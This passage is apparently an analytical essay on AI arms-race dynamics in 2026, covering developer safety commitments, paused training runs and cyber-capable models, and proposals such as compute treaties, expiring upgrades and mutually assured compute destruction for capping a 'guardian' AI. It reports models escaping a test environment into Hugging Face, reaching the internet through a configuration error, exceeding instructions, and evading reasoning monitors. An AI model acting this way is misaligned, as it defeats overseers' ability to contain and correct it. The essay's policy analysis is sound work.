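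Suppose this safety work takes nine months. Anthropic can finish it before the promise lapses if the nearest competitor is a year behind, but if the competitor is only six months behind, the promise lapses with at least a third of the work undone. Anthropic could still continue the delay, but its policy would no longer require it. A rival's progress therefore loosens the limit, as it does under an upgrade rule.

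Two other commitments work in the opposite direction. If all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Companies with such rules could push each other toward more safety. But the first commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so it doesn't apply if even one of them is careless or secretive.

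There is little sign that rivals responded to Anthropic's change by weakening their own policies. OpenAI's clause predated the change by ten months, so it cannot have been a response. Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy by July 2026 without reversing the change, and the latest still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In April, one revision strengthened oversight by authorising the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

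### Giving defenders the stronger model first

AI developers also argue for building and sharing more capable models to stay ahead of attackers. If attackers will soon have a model that can find hidden software flaws, they argue, defenders should get one first and repair the flaws. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies, lists an August OpenAI post titled "Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows". Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving security professionals access to its cyber models.

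Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in important software, and defenders can repair 200 a month. If attackers get a similar model after five months, defenders will have repaired all the flaws, but if they get one after two months, 600 will remain. Defenders therefore need a head start but don't need to stay more capable permanently. However, a stronger model will find flaws that the last one missed, so the same argument will justify the next release too. The argument then works like a rule that triggers upgrades based on how capable attackers are expected to be.

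In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful new model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, rivals kept advancing while Anthropic waited. This is consistent with background growth, but Mythos itself may also have made them work harder.

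OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. That September, it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. The *Preparedness Framework* reserves that level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI cited its own model's progress as the cause. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and was pausing some work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI began a limited release, restricting access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group. It had added safeguards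 in the meantime, but under the framework OpenAI's own leaders decide whether safeguards are good enough, on the advice of an internal group.

In November OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could supercharge attacks. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor. In a test designed to tempt it to go beyond its instructions, it did so about 7 times in 10,000, compared with 551 for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

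The early results show why security upgrades are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that OpenAI disclosed all the flaws to the software's owners, who repaired them. But a foreign government can see the repairs but not any flaws that OpenAI's customers keep secret.

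The Vanguard USA also reports complaints from security researchers that restrictions on OpenAI's programme put them at a disadvantage, since attackers can strip the protections from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers have a point, and the stronger their argument is, the harder it becomes to keep access limited. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, has a section on expanding access to trusted defenders. Withdrawing the model later would mean taking it away from people who had come to rely on it.

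### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always push limits upward, since companies repeatedly held back in the second half of 2026. The table lists the main restraints and their status in early December.

| Restraint | When it began | Reason the company gave | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | By August | A model's escape and Astra's hacking abilities | Over after about two weeks |
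| OpenAI puts its largest training run on hold | By August | The same | Resumed on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | By August | Safety of its own training | Over after several weeks |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | September | A model got around internet restrictions | Over after 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September | More time to meet safety standards | Still withheld, but GPT-6.2 Astra is out |
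| Anthropic delays training its next model | Planned for November | Better security and alignment | Due to start in January |
| Anthropic holds back general release of some newer models | By November | Better detection of misuse | Still in force |

No company said it had paused because a rival had advanced. OpenAI's first pauses followed a July incident in which one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as signs of growing risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was running the new monitoring on the escaped model because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities.

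These pauses also led to new safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for achieving set results. Monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing power, so a fixed supply of chips does about a sixth less work. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring these models in most settings and training them without live internet access. Safeguards can therefore ratchet up too, and stay in place after the scare that produced them, at least for a few months.

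The September stop was the most drastic. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post. The stop temporarily restricted what OpenAI could do with its systems, but did not reduce its stock of weights, chips and know-how.

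At the end of September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a broader push in the industry to slow down. OpenAI has kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on 17 November.

The replacement was not clearly easier to control. In OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement, which under the framework means that it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career engineer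 as an assistant. The release shows that withdrawing one version barely slowed the rise in the capability of the models OpenAI sells. It doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standards, since the company says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

Anthropic's delay is different because, according to Amodei, no safety incident prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026) reprints his explanation in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment, so it postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that over 100 more employees are following. Smaller research projects continue,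 which will make up for some of the lost time.

The delay also seems to go further than Anthropic's written policy requires. Under that policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a significant lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and nothing he says suggests that either condition applied. The weaker promise made in February left Anthropic free to be more careful in November, but it gave nobody grounds to insist on the delay.

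Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts, and that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. It concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. That warning is probably more reliable than a public essay, since Anthropic had little to gain from exaggerating the slowdown to investors.

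### Whether one company's restraint slows another

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, they gave reasons that had nothing to do with their rivals. The pauses therefore come close to testing whether AI development is a spiral or background growth. If competitors had been building mainly in response to OpenAI and Anthropic, they should have slowed down when the two companies did.

Google did not visibly slow down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article that mocks the calls for a slowdown, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This fits background growth slightly better than a strong reaction. The evidence is weak because Google presumably started training those models well before the pauses, and 11 days is too short to change a company's plans. Google may also have planned more releases than it made, but nobody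 outside the company knows.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, seem to have moved in step. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI's 11-day stop followed, and by late October Anthropic had disclosed its delay. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement that also called for limits. The two companies may have been encouraging each other, much as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991, or each may have been reacting to its own increasingly capable models, but two companies are too few to tell.

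Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. Despite their calls for limits, neither company had announced a general suspension. Keeping a model in the laboratory would protect the public from misuse, but the company would still have the model and could perhaps use it to build the next one.

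Anthropic has begun to limit that use as well. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help make future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would spare Anthropic the disadvantage of waiting alone. OpenAI, which says its September pause hurt its competitive position, has also asked for common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones.

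How much a delay hurts a developer depends on how close its competitors are. If Anthropic is three months ahead of the next American company, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. If it is six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, the same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A year's delay would put it behind all of them. In these cases, competition seems to be more a deadline for ending a pause than a reason to raise a limit. A guardian's operators would face the same deadline if an upgrade failed a safety test while rivals kept improving.

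Researchers disagree about whether companies should accept that deadline. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's view that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China appeared determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing. Even under his plan, then, when the pause ends depends on what a rival does, although the rival gets a chance to stop first.

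Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Extending it after a competitor has overtaken Anthropic would be much stronger evidence than the delay itself that a developer can keep to a limit while its rivals advance.

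## Upgrade rules designed to avoid escalation

The full arms-race objection depends on all four premises, so designers of an upgrade rule can avoid it by making any one of them false. They can keep rivals from growing, give rivals less reason to respond, make each response smaller, or make sure the cap comes back down. Most of the ideas below began as proposals for governments or treaties and need some adapting for a guardian AI.

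### Holding rivals down

Under premise 1, the cap rises when rivals become more capable. If rivals can't become more capable, the rule never raises the cap. Preventing their growth would also stop drift, which most of the other designs don't address.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is stricter than current practice, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took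 about four times as much computation.

The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule fairly easily, but it would have to run for years to break the ban.

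Governments could revise both thresholds during the negotiations or after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want few parties to decide on changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. They would start with an Executive Council of the United States and China. The council would often have reason to lower the thresholds, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation. If methods improved threefold every year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one trained with about 240 times as much today. To keep capability from rising, the council would have to cut the upper threshold to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the present lower threshold. The agreement therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

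Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry, end the American lead and give authoritarian governments some opportunities. The plan also has to cover everyone, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

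Rivals also advance by copying the leader. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, argues that the most effective way for the United States to slow Chinese AI is to slow its own. He thinks Chinese developers copy American ideas, train on the output of American models and probably benefit from spying. He suggests making AI companies devote 80 per cent of their computing budget to serving customers and 20 per cent to research and training. He thinks research and training now take about half. He tentatively guesses that the change would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

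If he is right about copying, a rival can have a high response ratio without fearing anyone. A rival that copies two fifths of every gain the guardian makes has an f of at least 0.4. Better security or less frequent upgrades would lower f.

### Upgrading only defensive skills

Operators could instead weaken premise 2 by freezing the guardian's general capability and improving only skills such as repairing software, spotting new diseases or protecting power grids. A guardian with a general capability of 20 might then go from 20 to 60 at repairing software and stay at 20 in everything else. Rivals would find this less alarming than a rise in general reasoning, as long as they could tell defensive skills from offensive ones. The upgrade might even lead attackers to invest less, as in Nagaraj and Lee's model, because they would have less to gain.

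Kokotajlo relies on something similar against terrorists. He favours "defensive accelerationism", which means investing heavily in defences so that the world can cope with terrorists who have AI. He would also keep terrorists from getting the weights of advanced models, because people with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. He concedes that this is one of his less satisfying answers.

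Another possibility is to make the guardian bad at AI research. In his group's scenario for the 2030s, governments decide that publicly released AIs should have this weakness. A guardian that had it could not design its own successor, and a rival that stole it would gain less. But it would also have trouble recognising dangerous AI research, which is a large part of its job.

The main difficulty is that an AI that learns to repair complicated software probably also gets better at reasoning about other complicated things. The operators would therefore have to test its general ability after each upgrade and discard upgrades that raised it too much. Defensive skills also don't stop a rival from building a dangerous AI. If a rival's general capability goes from 10 to 30, a guardian with excellent repair skills and a general capability of 20 may protect many of its owners' computers but be unable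 to shut down the rival's project.

### Letting upgrades expire

With a ratchet, the cap stays up until somebody acts to lower it. If each upgrade instead expires after a year unless the operators renew it, the cap comes down by default, and people who want to keep the upgrade have to justify it. This is an objection to premise 4.

Governments have tried putting expiry dates on emergency powers, with mixed results. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened government surveillance powers, and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, along with a similar power from 2004, until all three lapsed in March 2020. The National Emergencies Act ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over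 Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

People renew upgrades out of habit when renewal is easy and nobody loses much by voting for it. If each renewal vote has a 95 per cent chance of passing, an upgrade has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten of them. The rule could require fresh evidence each time, from somebody other than the guardian, or a larger majority for each renewal than for the last.

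But an expiry date can weaken the guardian too much at once. In the earlier example, the rival's crash programme led the operators to raise the guardian from 60 to 120. The rival then cancelled the programme but stayed at 70 because it was still reacting to the guardian. If the whole upgrade expired, the guardian would drop to 60, below its rival. The operators would do better to lower the cap in stages, as under the reversible cap. The ten cuts that brought it down to about 63 would take ten years with annual reviews but only two and a half with quarterly ones.

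A hostile rival could also use published expiry dates to predict when the guardian might be weakest. Operators who feared an attack on those dates would have a good reason to renew, even if the original threat no longer existed.

### A smaller margin and better measurement

Premise 3 requires the rivals' responses to be strong enough to trigger further upgrades. The loop gain is k × f, where k is the guardian's superiority margin and f is the share of the guardian's capability that rivals aim for, so a smaller margin weakens the cycle even if rivals behave as before. At a margin of 1.5, a rival that aims for 70 per cent of the guardian's capability causes a runaway race. At 1.2, the race settles unless the rival aims for more than 83 per cent.

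Poor measurement has a similar effect to a large margin, because careful operators add an allowance for what they may have missed. In the earlier example, a typical error of 10 per cent led them to set the cap at about 68 instead of 60, raising the effective margin from 1.5 to about 1.69. With errors a quarter as large, the allowance falls from 13 per cent to 3 per cent.

The table shows where the race settles when the rival would build 10 units anyway and wants 60 per cent of the guardian's capability.

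| Margin | Typical error | Loop gain with the allowance | Where the guardian settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.02 | Never |
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 0.93 | 218 |
| 1.2 | 10% | 0.81 | 72 |
| 1.2 | 2.5% | 0.74 | 48 |

Either improvement is enough to stop the runaway race, but reducing the margin has a much larger effect. It also leaves less room for error. With a margin of 1.5, the guardian loses its lead only if the operators underestimate the rival by a third or more. With a margin of 1.2, underestimating it by a sixth is enough. The operators should therefore improve their measurements before they reduce the margin.

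Chips are the easiest thing to measure. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that owners can declare and inspectors can visit. He also wants frontier developers to publish their research and the logs of their research data centres as they work. He thinks monthly inspections would give a dishonest company a month to cheat, and that experts at rival companies would notice things government auditors miss.

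But publishing everything makes copying easier. Suppose a guardian with a margin of 1.2 joins such a scheme, and the typical error in estimating its rival falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent. If the rival's response ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.7 because it can now read the guardian's methods, the loop gain rises from 0.81 to 0.87 despite the better estimates, and the guardian settles at 93 instead of 72. Operators would want a way to check a rival's work without publishing their own.

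Kokotajlo describes an AI auditor for personal data that examines the data where it is stored, answers one specific question and then deletes itself. A similar auditor might keep a laboratory's methods secret while reporting whether the laboratory had broken a limit. Both sides would have to trust the auditor, which is difficult if one of them built it.

### Reducing in turns

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse an arms race, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small concession, carries it out publicly and on schedule, and invites the other to reciprocate without demanding a specific response. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession is larger. If it tries to take advantage, the first side resists firmly but does no more than necessary. Neither side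 ever gives up the ability to defend itself.

A guardian's operators might announce that the cap will fall from 60 to 57 on a set date. This challenges premise 4, but it works only if premise 2 holds, because a rival that ignores the guardian's upgrades will ignore its reductions too. For example, a company that improves its AI to serve its customers has no reason to reciprocate.

Even with a reactive rival, one cut is not enough. If the rival starts at 40 and has a response ratio of 0.5, cutting the guardian's cap from 60 to 57 makes the rival drop by 1.5, to 38.5. The guardian then needs 57.75 to keep a margin of 1.5 times the rival's capability, so the upgrade rule starts to push the cap back towards 60. The cuts last only if they also make the rival less afraid, which is the change in attitude that Osgood's theory is about. If the rival's response ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the rival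 settles at 25 and the guardian at 37.5.

The best-known case came in June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. In August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the episode broadly supported the theory. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months earlier, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, so it had other reasons to want better relations. Both sides also gave up little, and the Soviet missile build-up continued.

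Gorbachev had less success with a unilateral halt to all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda and continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed tests in February 1987. Gorbachev's later troop cuts and the exchange with Bush in 1991 went better, though relations were already improving by then.

Laboratory evidence is more favourable. In 1978 the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed experiments, many of them simple games between students, and found broad support for Osgood's GRIT. But the players had far less at stake than governments do and could see each other's moves perfectly. GRIT can probably help two governments that already want to stop escalating, but there is little evidence that it can persuade an unwilling one.

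### Growth that a rival can undo

A more drastic answer to premise 4 is to add capability in a form that somebody else can destroy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) includes this idea in a long scenario presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as "slow everything down", but the plan would pause AI at roughly human level, which Kokotajlo thinks is weak enough to control and strong enough to double the economy every year.

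Under Plan A, governments do the policing instead of a guardian AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that governments jointly control the supply of new chips and inspect the data centres where the chips go. Companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium of governments decides which are too dangerous to use. The number of chips keeps growing, partly to run the economy and partly for research on making AI safe.

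All these chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo says that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have much more computing power. The plan's solution is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), under which each country can destroy the other's new data centres. MACD resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the stand-off described by Hendrycks and colleagues, except that both sides agree to make themselves vulnerable.

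Under the deal, new American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep running, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in a country such as Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's data centres, unless the staff there destroyed the chips first. Either way, nobody would have to bomb a site near Washington or Beijing, and both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

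A guardian's operators could apply this to upgrades by running any capability above an agreed level only on hardware that a rival can switch off. The rival would then have less reason to fear an upgrade, which also weakens premise 2. But a rival that planned to break the rules could switch off the guardian first.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson supports the basic idea of Plan A but thinks it could make a breakdown much more dangerous. Countries would add computing power while they hold software back, and that computing power could then fuel an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI so quickly that capability shoots up. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable buildings.

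His estimates use the plan's figures, in which computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and the full ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it about 625 times faster.

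| | Breakdown in 2033 | Breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power compared with 2030 | About 100 times | About 10,000 times |
| Speed of an intelligence explosion | About 25 times faster | About 600 times faster |
| Time for one that would have taken a year | About two weeks | Less than a day |

The 600-fold speedup for 2040 is probably too high, because some steps take the same time however many chips there are. If a tenth of the original year was spent waiting for experiments that nobody could speed up, the explosion would take about 37 days in 2040, which is only ten times faster but still fast enough to surprise most governments.

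Unused software adds to the problem because companies publish their algorithms, including those the governments forbid, so a country that left the deal could use all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an explosion. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson says that if extinction were already 99 per cent likely, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10 per cent and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the plan could create a new danger.

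### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

MACD is supposed to remove the means for an explosion before one starts, but Davidson doubts that it would work. If inspectors take several days to notice a violation, the explosion may already be over, or the violator may have copied its models and methods elsewhere. Violators might also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to help with this, though he admits that people who strengthen the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

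Kokotajlo thinks public research logs would expose a violation about as quickly as anything could. This is a good answer as long as a country keeps publishing honest logs, but it is weaker if the country falsifies them.

Davidson's doubt about speed concerns what happens after detection, since a violator could secretly disable the shutdown codes and fly in troops to defend its data centres. He would keep American forces away from American data centres abroad, and apply the same rule to every other country. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach, the United States could no longer stop Europe without China's help, and Europe and China could cheat together.

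He worries most about whether a country would be willing to punish a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or do nothing and keep its own. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears the other will retaliate, but here that fear discourages China from punishing the violation. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

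Destroying the data centres would not help China catch up either. Each country would keep older computing power in storage, out of the other's reach. In the scenario for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but would have about a tenth as much after mutual destruction. Davidson mentions a possible fix, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

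Kokotajlo agrees that destroying another country's chips would have huge consequences, and thinks it should, because otherwise countries might do it over a trade dispute. If a violation is frightening enough, he expects a major power to accept those consequences and act. If nobody is frightened enough to act, he thinks the danger is probably moderate, and the world will at least have had several more years to prepare.

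This reply works only if governments judge the danger correctly. Kokotajlo himself imagines a scenario in which a new president strongly favours AI, some American companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence and go ahead, and other governments are too unsure to stop them. He says his group's greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at around 15 per cent even if countries adopt Plan A.

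### Growing software first

Davidson would reverse the order, banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, countries would need years to build the chips before they could race at full speed. He grants that more chips are probably a safer source of capability than new software. More efficient designs may reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read, while developers with plenty of chips can run large models that reason in words. New software is also easier for secret projects to steal.

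His strongest argument is that people don't yet know which order is safer. Governments that start with software can build more chips later, but those that start with chips would have to destroy valuable factories to change course, which they would be very reluctant to do.

Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative plan". He prefers his own because governments can destroy a data centre but "can’t really uninvent algorithms". He also expects new kinds of AI to cause more unexpected safety problems than larger versions of existing ones. Extra chips would let developers use safe methods that need ten times as much computing power. A reader who replied to Forethought adds that software progress is less predictable and harder to govern, because a breakthrough might make small amounts of computing power dangerous.

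Both men are trying to avoid a ratchet, but they disagree about whether chips or algorithms are harder to give up. Algorithms are harder to remove physically, but chips have owners, workers and customers who will fight to keep them. A rule for a guardian AI could combine the two approaches by limiting both its chips and its algorithms, but the AI would then fall behind faster if its rivals limited neither.

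### Who decides when capability may rise

Somebody has to decide when AI may become more capable. The blogger 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A has plenty of detail about inspection and destruction but almost none about how governments would make that decision.

In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let AIs pick up new skills on the job. American regulators want to ban it, partly because a safety test done before release would no longer be a good guide to how the system behaves afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that also covers the United States. 1a3orn objects that agreements are supposed to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Few governments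 would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes short of destruction. But any voting rule acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

In a reply to 1a3orn, one of the plan's authors says they debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks research transparency and MACD would be an improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. He may be right, but this leaves open when an upgrade should happen.

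Small changes could be harder to deal with than large ones. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that improves its model with a new training dataset. American regulators notice only gradually that the model has become more capable, and other companies copy the method before anyone objects. By the time tests suggest that the method makes models more deceptive, the president is busy with a war and other matters. The commenter doubts that regulating algorithms this way could slow progress by more than half, and would prefer to control chips and factories because they are physical objects.

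An upgrade rule specifies exactly when a guardian's cap should rise, but the trigger is a rival's strength rather than evidence that people can control a stronger guardian. Designers could require both, so that operators raise the cap only if a rival has grown stronger and the upgraded guardian passes its safety tests. They would then need to decide in advance what to do if the rival has grown stronger but the guardian fails.

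### When a real rival appears

A guardian that is slow to grow or quick to shrink may be too weak when a dangerous rival appears. Suppose inspectors estimate the strongest rival's capability at 40, but a hidden project has reached 50. A guardian kept at 1.5 times the inspectors' estimate would be at 60, still stronger than the hidden project, but one kept at 1.2 times the estimate would be at only 48. An expired upgrade, a recent cut or a rival's control of the switch could also leave the guardian weaker than the hidden project.

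Kokotajlo objects that under a complete halt to AI progress, a secret project would eventually overtake everyone else. He would let the open projects advance fast enough to stay ahead of a possible secret project, but no faster, because it would probably be stealing their work. This is very close to a rule for upgrading a guardian AI, and it has the same risk that each advance strengthens the rival it is meant to outpace.

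A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would prefer to destroy most advanced chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. He estimates that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would make a collapse of the deal much less urgent. Kokotajlo replies that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter little in Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but could matter a great deal in a world with hardly any other chips. The commenter thinks spies would probably find such a project and that most of its chips would fail after about five years. Kokotajlo says he is unsure which plan is better.

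Operators could train a stronger guardian in advance and lock it away until several governments agreed to release it. They could then keep a weak guardian in ordinary times without needing months to build a better one. But rivals would count the stored guardian when they decided what to build, and the low cap on the weaker one would not reassure them if the governments could release the stronger one within a day. A six-month release process would give rivals time to respond, but it would also give time to a hidden project that had already overtaken the weak guardian.
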